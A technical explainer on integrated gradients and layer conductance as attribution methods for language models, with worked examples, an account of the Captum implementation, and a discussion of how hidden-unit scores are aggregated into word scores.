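# Layer conductance in language models: how it scores words and what the scores can explain

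## Words, layers and integrated gradients

Layer conductance measures how much each unit in one layer of a neural network contributed to a particular output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced it in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) and tried it on an image classifier and on a network that rates the sentiment of reviews. Other researchers have since applied it to language models, often to work out which words of a prompt mattered to the model's answer. It extends integrated gradients, an older method that divides an output among a network's inputs. Understanding either method requires knowing how a language model gets from a prompt to a prediction.

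### From a prompt to a prediction

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a page of course notes on attribution, uses the prompt "The capital of France is" as an example with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The task is to predict the next word, which should be "Paris".

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words like these five usually make one token each, but the software splits rarer words into pieces. In Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial on an older Google model, "empower" becomes "em" and "power". Each token has a position in the sequence, so "France" is at position 4 and "is" at position 5.

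A lookup table then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that the model learned in training. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), these vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small models and can contain tens of thousands in large ones. After this step, the model works only with vectors.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic for decoder-only models, the GPT-like design that predicts text from left to right. Write $x_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, with $x_i^0$ as the embedding. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer makes two additions:

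$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attention}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Attention brings in information only from position $i$ and earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block) uses only the vector at its own position. It multiplies that vector by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for the numbers just after the nonlinear step and call any other single entry of a vector a "unit". Work on conductance uses the two words more loosely.

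The vector $x_i^l$ is the hidden state at position $i$ in layer $l$. A model with twelve layers produces sixty hidden states for this prompt, in a grid of five columns and twelve rows. The hidden state above "France" can contain information from "The", "capital" and "of", but not from "is", which comes later. The model makes its prediction from the last column, so information from "France" can only reach the prediction through attention. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers. It can use only the current token to predict the next one, so for this prompt it would use only "is".

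Each block adds its output to what was there before, so each column holds the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues believe that part of the stream at one position is often reserved for information about other tokens. The word at the foot of a column marks the column's position in the text, but by the middle layers its contents may have come from several words.

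After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state above "is" by an output matrix, which yields one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and "Paris" has the highest probability if its logit is the largest.

The final hidden state is a sum, so the logit of "Paris" is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues split it into a term for each attention head (attention runs as several heads in parallel), a term for each MLP and a term for the last token's embedding. These terms cover only direct contributions to the last position. An MLP that did essential work at the position of "France" gets no term of its own, even if attention later carried its result to the last position. Tracing such indirect effects requires a different method.

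### Attribution, and the trouble with a single gradient

An attribution is a number that measures how much an input or a hidden unit contributed to an output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for inputs. Given a function $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a baseline input $x'$, an attribution is a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. The baseline is an input that carries no information, such as a black image. The definition includes a baseline because when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it, usually implicitly, with what would have happened without that cause.

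$F$ has to be a single number, and for the France prompt the natural choice is the logit of "Paris". This choice affects the result, because a high logit for "Paris" reflects both the grammar of the sentence, which requires a name, and the geography that makes "Paris" the right one. Ferrando and colleagues describe contrastive methods that instead use the difference between two logits, which narrows the question to why "Paris" got a higher logit than, say, "Rome".

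One way to get an attribution is ablation, which means deleting or masking a word such as "France", running the model again and measuring how far the output falls. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes this approach as common but computationally intensive, since every word needs a fresh run. Ablation can also miss words that matter, because if two words carry the same clue, removing either one may change nothing, and both then score close to zero.

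Gradients take less computation, because a single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every number in every embedding. The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as the input changes slightly. If the gradient is 3, raising the input by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. Analysts then reduce each token's gradients to one score, for instance by multiplying each gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adding up the products.

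The weakness is that a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable,

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Starting from $x = 0$, the function climbs steadily from 0 to 1, reaches 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 2. The output has gone from 0 to 1, and $x$ is the only thing that could have caused it. Yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so a gradient-based score gives $x$ no credit at all. Multiplying the gradient by the input does not help, because two times zero is still zero.

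This flattening is called saturation. It can also occur in a language model that is already nearly certain of "Paris". A small change to the embedding of "France" then barely changes the probability of "Paris", although removing the word would lower it sharply.

### Integrated gradients

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose is to measure the gradient all the way from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients follows the straight line between the two, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies the average by the distance that each input travelled:

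$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For text, the baseline is often a set of all-zero embeddings. With that baseline, the network receives all five embeddings of the France prompt at half their size when $\alpha = 0.5$. Each gradient along the path accounts for a small change in the output, and the integral adds up these changes.

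In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average gradient is 0.5. The distance is 2, so the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the increase in the output.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. With five evenly spaced points, at $x$ = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the attribution is 0.8, which is too low. Twenty-five points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear.

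They could speak of a right value because integrated gradients has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Suppose the logit of "Paris" is 15 for the real prompt and 3 for the zero embeddings. The scores of all the numbers in all five embeddings must then total 12. Some scores may be negative because their inputs lowered the logit. Adding the scores within each embedding gives one score per token, and these five scores also total 12.

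Integrated gradients scores divide up the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores can be treated as shares of the prediction itself. This works well for a probability but less well for a logit, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit of zero has no special meaning.

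Completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic. Captum's *Layer Attribution*, the manual page for an open-source library that many of these studies use, describes an option that reports the gap between the two sides of the equation. A small gap means the software took enough steps, but it is not evidence that the credit went to the right inputs, since many different ways of dividing the credit add up to the same total.

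Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of this. Let $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is the smaller variable and the only one with a nonzero gradient, so integrated gradients assigns 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. The Shapley–Shubik method, from economics, switches the variables on one at a time and averages each one's effect over the possible orders, which gives each variable one half. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective". Ablation scores each variable 1, for a total of 2, because setting either one to zero takes the output to zero.

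Words in a sentence often depend on one another in this way. "Capital" and "France" are both necessary for "Paris", and how much credit each gets depends partly on the method. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their technique does not address interactions between inputs or how the network combines them. They justify it with axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable attribution should meet, because no experimental test they could think of could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test input. One axiom is that if only one input differs from the baseline and the output changes, that input must get some credit. Plain gradients violate this axiom, as the saturated function shows.

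### Which word, which unit, and what it represents

Integrated gradients scores a model's inputs, which for a language model are words. A researcher might want to know two other things about the same prediction, and discussions of attribution tend to mix up the three.

An example with a hidden step helps to distinguish them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, looks at how the model works out that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. The study reports that the model represents "Texas" in an internal step, which the researchers could both see and manipulate.

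"Dallas" is a good candidate for the word in the prompt that mattered, and ablation or integrated gradients can measure how much it mattered. Finding which layer or unit carried the effect gives a location in the network, perhaps a group of units in a middle layer. What those units represent is a separate question. They represent "Texas", which appears nowhere in the prompt, so no ranking of the prompt's words could contain it.

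Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that many researchers have tried to discover what a hidden unit does, often by adjusting an image until the unit responds strongly, but that this work does not establish whether the unit was important to any given prediction. A unit can also have a large importance score even if nobody knows what it represents.

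Finding out what a hidden state represents requires other methods, such as the logit lens. It applies the model's final rescaling and output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the network ended there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses it to find the layer at which the model's top candidate for the next token stops changing. The list for each layer doesn't show which prompt words led to those tokens.

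Dhamdhere and colleagues devised conductance to measure the importance of hidden units. A unit's conductance is the part of the integrated-gradients attribution that flows through it. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* lists integrated gradients under "primary attribution", which relates inputs to output, and lists conductance only in the groups for layers and neurons. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) uses conductance for a similar purpose, averaging the absolute conductances within each block of a vision-language model to get a single score for the block.

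Layer conductance was designed to find the hidden units that carry an effect, but much of the work described here uses it to rank the words that caused the effect. Each hidden state in a language model belongs to a token position, so it is easy to add up the conductances at that position and credit the total to the word there. Captum's BERT tutorial does this when it reports that the question word "what" gains attribution from layer one to layer nine. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) does the same for GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, adding the scores of word pieces to score each whole word. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) comes closer to separating the two uses, with integrated gradients among its methods for scoring words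 and conductance for comparing layers, but it also records a conductance value for every word in every layer.

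## How conductance divides an output among hidden units

Conductance takes the change in output that integrated gradients attributes to the inputs and attributes it to the units of a hidden layer instead. Dhamdhere and colleagues derived conductance from integrated gradients using the chain rule, the calculus rule for differentiating nested functions.

### The two definitions

Take a hidden layer with units $y_1, \dots, y_m$, and assume that the inputs can affect the output $F$ only through these units. The chain rule then splits the gradient for input $x_i$ into one term per unit:

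$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_1} + \dots + \frac{\partial y_m}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_m}$$

Each term multiplies the rate at which the unit changes with the input by the rate at which the output changes with the unit. If raising $x_i$ by 0.01 raises $y_j$ by 0.02, and the output rises three times as fast as $y_j$, the path through $y_j$ adds 0.06 to the output.

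Substituting the sum into the integrated-gradients formula splits each input's attribution in the same way. The part that belongs to unit $y$ is the conductance of $y$ for input $i$:

$$\text{Cond}_i^{y}(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Adding up over the inputs gives the total conductance of the unit:

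$$\text{Cond}^{y}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The conductances can be arranged in a table with a row for each input $i$, a column for each hidden unit $j$, and $\text{Cond}_i^{y_j}$ in the cells. Each row adds up to the integrated-gradients score of one input, and each column adds up to the total conductance of one unit. The row totals add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, because integrated gradients satisfies completeness. The column totals add up to the same number because they sum the same cells, so conductance satisfies completeness too.

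Dhamdhere and colleagues use the cells to explain what a unit does and the column totals to judge how important it is. In their sentiment network, for example, they found three filters (groups of units that apply one pattern detector along the text) with high conductance for "this is not good", concentrated on the words "not good". When they ran about 4,000 other sentences through the network, the same filters also had high conductance for other negations, for diminishing phrases and for some stray errors. For language models, people usually compute layer conductance as the column totals only.

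A unit gets zero conductance if changing it never changes the output, or if it never changes as the inputs move away from the baseline. Because conductance only divides up the output's change from the baseline, a unit that stays at the same large value from the zero embeddings to the real prompt scores zero, even if the output depends heavily on it.

### A path through the hidden layer

The formula seems to require a lot of computation because it contains a derivative for every pair of input and hidden unit. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their first implementation, which added several gradient operators to the TensorFlow library, "didn't scale very well". Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) give a likely reason in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*. Standard software is built to compute the gradients of one output with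 respect to many quantities, but here it has to compute the gradients of many hidden units.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that the column totals don't require the pairwise derivatives at all. Their proof starts by making explicit which quantities vary with $\alpha$. Write $\gamma_{x_i}(\alpha) = x_i' + \alpha(x_i - x_i')$ for the value of input $i$ at point $\alpha$ on the line, and $\gamma_y(\alpha)$ for the value that unit $y$ takes when the network receives that input. Total conductance is then

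$$\text{Cond}^{y}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial \gamma_y} \cdot \frac{\partial \gamma_y}{\partial \gamma_{x_i}}\, d\alpha$$

On a straight line each input moves at a constant speed, so $x_i - x_i'$ equals $d\gamma_{x_i}/d\alpha$ at every point. A constant can move inside an integral, and the sum over inputs can move inside with it:

$$= \int_0^1 \sum_i \frac{d\gamma_{x_i}}{d\alpha} \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial \gamma_y} \cdot \frac{\partial \gamma_y}{\partial \gamma_{x_i}}\, d\alpha$$

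The factor $\partial F / \partial \gamma_y$ is the same for every input, so it comes out of the sum:

$$= \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial \gamma_y} \left( \sum_i \frac{\partial \gamma_y}{\partial \gamma_{x_i}} \cdot \frac{d\gamma_{x_i}}{d\alpha} \right) d\alpha$$

The bracket adds up how much each input's movement changes $y$. By the chain rule, this is simply the rate at which $y$ changes as $\alpha$ grows:

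$$\text{Cond}^{y}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial \gamma_y} \cdot \frac{d\gamma_y}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The separate inputs no longer appear in the formula. It multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to the unit by the change in the unit's value, and accumulates the product along the path. In their work on positional bias, Rahimi and colleagues use this form for hidden states, with the next token's logit as the output, and add up the results at each position.

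Conductance applies integrated gradients to the hidden layer instead of the input, except that the path is usually curved. As the input moves along a straight line, the hidden values follow a curve determined by the lower layers. Using a straight line in the hidden layer would be simpler but can assign the wrong credit, as in an example from the published version of the conductance paper (2019). Two inputs go from 0 to 1, and the output is $x_1 x_2$. The hidden units are $y_1 = x_1^2$ and $y_2 = x_2$, so the output is also $\sqrt{y_1}\, y_2$. Since $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$, it should get the same credit as $x_1$, which integrated gradients gives one half. A straight line in the hidden layer gives $y_1$ one third. (The paper gives two thirds because it drops a factor of one half when differentiating the square root, but neither number is one half.) The curve $y_1 = \alpha^2$, $y_2 = \alpha$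 gives $y_1$ one half.

Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that no single path chosen without regard to the lower layers can avoid such mismatches in general. They call their own path "arguably the most natural" choice, but don't prove that it is the only one that avoids them.

Lundstrom and colleagues note that the hidden path need not be monotone, so the curve can also double back. Let $y_1 = 4x(1-x)$, $y_2 = x$ and $F = y_1 y_2$, with $x$ going from 0 to 1. The unit $y_1$ climbs to 1 at the halfway point and returns to 0. It is zero at both the baseline and the real input, yet its conductance is $-2/3$, because it rises while $y_2$ is small and falls while $y_2$ is large. The conductance of $y_2$ is $+2/3$, so completeness holds. A unit's score can therefore come entirely from its activity at intermediate inputs that nobody typed. Ablating $y_1$ on the real input would change nothing, because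 it is already zero there.

### Adding up the steps

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $n$ steps. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the point $k/n$ of the way from the baseline to the input, and $y(x^{(k)})$ the value of the unit there. The version in Shrikumar and colleagues is

$$\text{Cond}^{y}(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial y} \Big( y(x^{(k)}) - y(x^{(k-1)}) \Big)$$

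The program runs the network on the baseline and records the hidden layer's values. It then moves the input one step towards the real prompt, runs the network again and records the new values. One backward pass gives the gradient of the output with respect to every unit in the layer. For each unit, the program multiplies this gradient by the change in the unit's value over that step and adds the product to a running total. It repeats this until the input reaches the real prompt. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it does for integrated gradients.

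The shortcut gives only the column totals, so it can't show which inputs a unit's score came from. Lundstrom and colleagues recover some of this information by nudging only a chosen group of inputs at each point and measuring how the hidden units respond. This gives every unit's conductance for that group. They used patches of an image as the groups, but the numbers in one word's embedding would also work.

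A small network shows how the sum behaves. It has one input, $x$, which goes from 0 to 1, and two hidden units, $y_1 = 2x$ and $y_2 = -x$. The output is

$$F = \min(y_1, 1) + y_2$$

The output is 0 at the baseline and $1 - 1 = 0$ at the input. The output rises with $y_1$ until $y_1$ reaches 1, at $x = 0.5$, and ignores it after that. The exact conductances are

$$\text{Cond}^{y_1} = \int_0^{0.5} 1 \cdot 2\, d\alpha + \int_{0.5}^{1} 0 \cdot 2\, d\alpha = 1, \qquad \text{Cond}^{y_2} = \int_0^1 1 \cdot (-1)\, d\alpha = -1$$

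The conductances of the two hidden units add up to 0, the change in the output. Integrated gradients gives the input $x$ a score of 0, so only the hidden units' scores show that two contributions cancelled.

With five steps, the calculation goes as follows:

| $x$ at the end of the step | Change in $y_1$ | Gradient for $y_1$ | Added to $y_1$'s score | Added to $y_2$'s score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
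| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 | | 0.8 | −1.0 |

The score for $y_1$ should be 1, and the error comes from the step between 0.4 and 0.6. During the first half of that step, $y_1$ is still raising the output, but the sum uses the gradient at the end of the step, which is already zero, so it omits this increase. The two scores therefore add up to −0.2, although the output changed by 0. The completeness check measures this gap, and the usual response is to take more steps. For any odd number of steps $n$, the score for $y_1$ is $1 - 1/n$, which is 0.96 for 25 steps and about 0.99 for 101.

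When large positive and negative scores cancel, it makes more sense to compare the gap with the sum of the absolute scores, which is 1.8 in this case. People often judge the gap as a percentage of the change in the output, but that's impossible here because the change is zero.

A small gap can also be misleading. Suppose both units equal $2x$ and the output is now $\min(y_1, 1) - \min(y_2, 1)$. Five steps then give scores of 0.8 and −0.8, which add up to exactly 0, as they should, but both are 20% too small in magnitude. It is safer to double the number of steps as well and check whether the individual scores change.

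The number of steps needed depends on the network. Shrikumar and colleagues compared 10 steps with 100 on a classifier of handwritten digits, measuring error against the effect of ablating units. The average error in the first convolutional layer was 457.9 with 10 steps and 458.5 with 100, while the running time rose from 564 to 1,083 seconds. A shortage of steps therefore didn't cause the error. The network was small, though, and Sundararajan and colleagues used many more steps for their translation system.

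### What Captum calculates

Both studies by Rahimi and colleagues used the `LayerConductance` class in Captum. The user supplies a model, a layer, an input and the output to explain. The baseline is zero and the number of steps is 50 unless the user changes them.

For 50 steps, the software runs the model at 51 points along the line. It subtracts the layer's values at each point from those at the next, multiplies the differences by the gradients and adds up the products. Captum takes the gradient at the start of each step, whereas Shrikumar and colleagues take it at the end. In the example above, with six evenly spaced points, the start-of-step gradients are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so $y_1$ gets 1.2 instead of 0.8. Both versions approach 1 as the steps get smaller.

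By default, Captum spaces the points unevenly, using the Gauss–Legendre rule, a standard way of approximating integrals. The rule's accuracy normally depends on giving each point a specific weight. `LayerConductance` uses the points but ignores the weights, so its sum may be less accurate than the rule usually is. The rule also places no points at the ends of the line. With 51 points, the sum misses about 0.05% of the line at each end, which is harmless unless the output changes very sharply near the baseline.

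The result has the same shape as the layer, with one total conductance per unit. A separate Captum class, `NeuronConductance`, breaks down a single unit's score by input. The completeness gap, which Captum reports as the "convergence delta", measures numerical error only if the chosen layer carries everything that reaches the output.

### Layers with a way around them

The proof of completeness assumes that the inputs affect the output only through the chosen layer. Skip connections, which carry a vector past a block and add it back afterwards, break this assumption.

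Suppose a skip connection carries $r = x$, an MLP produces $m = 2x$, and the output is $r + m$. When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 3. The MLP's conductance is 2, and the skip connection accounts for the remaining 1. A completeness check on the MLP alone would show a gap of 1 even though the MLP's score is correct, and adding more integration steps would not close it.

Every block of a transformer has such a connection, because it adds its output to the residual stream. For the GPT-like models described earlier, the full set of hidden states after a layer, at every position, satisfies the assumption, since it contains everything the later layers receive from the prompt. The output of an MLP or attention block alone doesn't satisfy it, because the rest of the stream bypasses the block.

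In their brain study, Rahimi and colleagues computed conductance over the MLP in each block of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Phi-2. They then found the "dominant" layer for each word, the one with the highest average conductance. Their scores measure the effect of what each MLP added, including its effects through later layers. They exclude the effect of anything that bypassed the MLP, so "layer" in those results means the layer's MLP.

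When conductance is computed over the complete hidden states, completeness makes the scores in every layer add up to the same total, $F(x) - F(x')$. The signed scores therefore show how credit is spread within each layer, but their totals can't show that one layer mattered more than another. To rank layers, researchers have to use another method, such as scoring the separate blocks or adding up absolute values.

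Much of a word's influence may bypass a block through the skip connection. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) used the chain rule to score each path through the model by its own product of gradients. There were far too many paths to check, so they built influential ones greedily, adding the node at each layer that kept the influence highest. Between layers, a path could go through an attention head or the skip connection around the heads. Skip connections made up 75.4% of these nodes across their grammar and sentiment tasks. In sentences that tested whether BERT preferred "is" or "are", the influence of the subject "farmer" or "farmers" stayed at the subject's position until an attention head in the last layer moved it. This suggests that what goes around a block can be important. However, the 75.4% is a share of nodes, not of credit,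 and covers only the connections around attention, so it doesn't measure how much an MLP's conductance leaves out.

### Simpler scores for a hidden unit

Many researchers judge hidden units by simpler numbers, and Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three of them. The activation is just the unit's value, $y$. Gradient times activation is $y \cdot \partial F / \partial y$ at the real input. Internal influence is the average gradient along the path:

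$$\text{IntInf}^{y}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial y}\, d\alpha$$

It comes from Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, who define it more generally as the average gradient over any chosen set of inputs. For the network with output $\min(y_1, 1) + y_2$, where the output changed by 0, the four scores are:

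| Score | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Internal influence | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Conductance | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A unit's activation can have the wrong sign as a measure of its effect on the output, because it doesn't depend on the layers after the unit. A ReLU unit's activation is never negative, but the next layer may multiply it by a negative weight. Suppose $y = \text{ReLU}(x)$ and the output is $-y$. When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the activation is +1, but the unit's conductance is −1, which matches the change in the output.

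Gradient times activation is computed only at the real input, so it fails under saturation, as plain gradients do. In the table, $y_1$ scores 0 although it raised the output by 1. The 2018 and 2019 versions of the conductance paper both illustrate this with $y = 2x$ and an output of $\max(y, 1)$. The output should be $\min(y, 1)$, because $\max(y, 1)$ is flat at the baseline and still rising at the input.

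Gradient times activation can also be far too large. Let the output be $\max(y - 1, 0)$ with $y = x$, and let $x$ go from 0 to 1.1. The output rises by only 0.1, which is the score conductance gives. But the gradient at the input is 1 and the activation is 1.1, so gradient times activation gives 1.1, eleven times too much. Both versions of the paper set the input just below 1, where the gradient is zero and gradient times activation correctly gives zero. The example works only if the input is just above 1. If the output is changed to $2\max(y - 1, 0) - y$, the sign is wrong too, because the output falls by 0.9 and gradient times activation still gives +1.1.

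Internal influence leaves out how far a unit moved and in which direction. If a unit computes $y = -x$ and the network outputs $y$, the output falls by 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. The gradient of the output with respect to $y$ is +1 all along the path, so internal influence is +1, while conductance is −1. The size of internal influence also depends on the unit's arbitrary scale. It is 0.01 for a unit $y = 100x$ followed by division by 100, and 100 for a unit $y = x/100$ followed by multiplication by 100. Both networks compute the same function, and conductance is 1 in each.

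Leino and colleagues dispute that these are mistakes. They distinguish attribution, the amount of an output that belongs to a unit, from influence, the sensitivity of the output to the unit, and they see no reason why influences should add up to the change in the output. They point out that game theory, the source of much of this mathematics, has one well-known measure of voting power that satisfies completeness and another that doesn't. On their reading, +1 is the right answer for $y = -x$, because raising $y$ would raise the output. This is a fair defence of internal influence as a measure of sensitivity, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to divide an output into shares, which is the purpose of conductance.

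Both groups consider activation a poor measure of a unit's importance. Leino and colleagues kept only selected units in one layer of an image classifier and tested how well the reduced network recognised a single class. The full network recognised 14% of the chainsaw images. The reduced network recognised 71% with the best selection by influence and 21% with the best selection by activation.

In a related test of all four scores, Dhamdhere and colleagues picked the highest-scoring filters for a set of classes and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. Over four sets of image classes, classifiers with five filters chosen by conductance were 68.9% accurate, compared with 56.9% for gradient times activation, 48.5% for internal influence and 46.5% for activation. With twenty filters, the gap was smaller, at 87.8% for conductance and 84.4% for gradient times activation. Conductance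 also gave the highest accuracy on a text task, which was to sort questions by the type of answer they need. With five filters, its accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for internal influence. With twenty, it was 93.6%, compared with 92.1% for activation, a difference of about nine questions out of 566.

Conductance therefore seems best at picking out a small number of useful units, and the choice of score matters less as that number grows. But a filter can help identify a class without contributing much to any particular prediction. In the 2018 ablation tests, gradient times activation matched the effect of removing single filters more closely than conductance did.

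## From scores at hidden positions to scores for words

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 numbers in each hidden state, so for the five tokens of "The capital of France is", Captum's `LayerConductance` returns 3,840 conductances per layer. To turn these into word scores, researchers add up the conductances at each position, usually rescale the totals, and join the pieces of any word the tokenizer split. Each step loses some information. A larger problem is that the total at the position of "France" doesn't measure what the word "France" contributed, whatever arithmetic they choose.

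### Adding up the numbers at a position

In their work on positional bias, Rahimi and colleagues add up the conductances of all the units at a position. If $c_{s,d}$ is the conductance of unit $d$ at position $s$, the score of the position is

$$C(s) = \sum_{d} c_{s,d}$$

Taking the mean instead of the sum divides every score by 768 and leaves the ranking alone.

A different choice can change the ranking. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the mean with the L2 norm, which squares the numbers, adds them up and takes the square root:

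$$\lVert c_s \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_d c_{s,d}^2}$$

Suppose one position has two units with conductances of 5 and −5, and another has two units with conductances of 1 and 1. The second position ranks higher by sum (2 versus 0), but the first ranks higher by norm (7.1 versus 1.4). The sum measures the net effect through the position, so it hides large effects that cancel. The norm reflects the size of those effects but not whether they helped or hurt the prediction.

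The norm also depends on how the network stores its information. Suppose two units both rise from 0 to 1 and the output is $3h_1 - 3h_2$. Their conductances are 3 and −3. An engineer could rewrite the network to store $u = h_1 + h_2$ and $v = h_1 - h_2$ instead, without changing any of its outputs. The output is now $3v$. Since $v$ stays at 0 and $u$ has no effect on the output, both conductances are 0. The sum is 0 in both versions, but the norm falls from 4.2 to 0.

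Researchers combine the scores across dimensions into one score per word in different ways. Captum's code for language models sums them. In their brain study, Rahimi and colleagues sum the absolute values for most of their input attributions and use the L2 norm for one. Two studies can therefore run the same attribution method on the same prompt and rank the words differently.

### Signs and scales

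A signed score shows whether a position raised or lowered the output. Taking absolute values gives the same score to a position that raised the output for "Paris" and one that lowered it by the same amount, and the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. But signed scores can cancel when added or averaged, so a word that scores +2 in one prompt and −2 in another averages zero.

Researchers also rescale scores to make prompts comparable. In the positional-bias study, the rescaled scores in each sequence sum to 1. For example, dividing scores of 4, 1 and 1 by their total of 6 gives 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. But scores of 6, −5 and −0.9 total only 0.1, so they become 60, −50 and −9. Lowering the first score from 6 to 5.8 would make the total −0.1 and reverse the sign of every rescaled score, giving −58, 50 and 9.

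When completeness holds, every layer has the same total for a given prompt, so dividing by it affects comparisons between prompts but not within one. If a prompt's logit ends up close to its baseline value, the total is near zero, and the rescaled scores become so large that they can dominate an average. Rahimi and colleagues average rescaled scores over hundreds of windows of text and don't report checking for totals near zero.

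Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores is safer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does this for its word scores, partly because some of them are negative:

$$\hat{\phi}_i = \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

The scores 6, −5 and −0.9 become 0.50, −0.42 and −0.08. They keep their signs and can't exceed 1 in size, but the rescaling removes their overall magnitude. Two words that each contributed 0.01 to the output get 0.5 each, and so do two words that each contributed 10. Publishing the unscaled total next to the scores would let readers tell such cases apart.

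### Joining the pieces of a word

According to Captum's tutorial on Llama 2, separate scores for "Pal" and "m" make little sense when the tokenizer splits "Palm" into those two pieces. Researchers and tools combine such scores in different ways. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums the pieces' Shapley-based scores to preserve their total, and Rahimi and colleagues sum conductances in the same way. *Learning to Explain* (2026) gives a word the highest score among its pieces. Inseq, a toolkit for attributing generated text, by default keeps the score with the largest absolute value when it merges a span.

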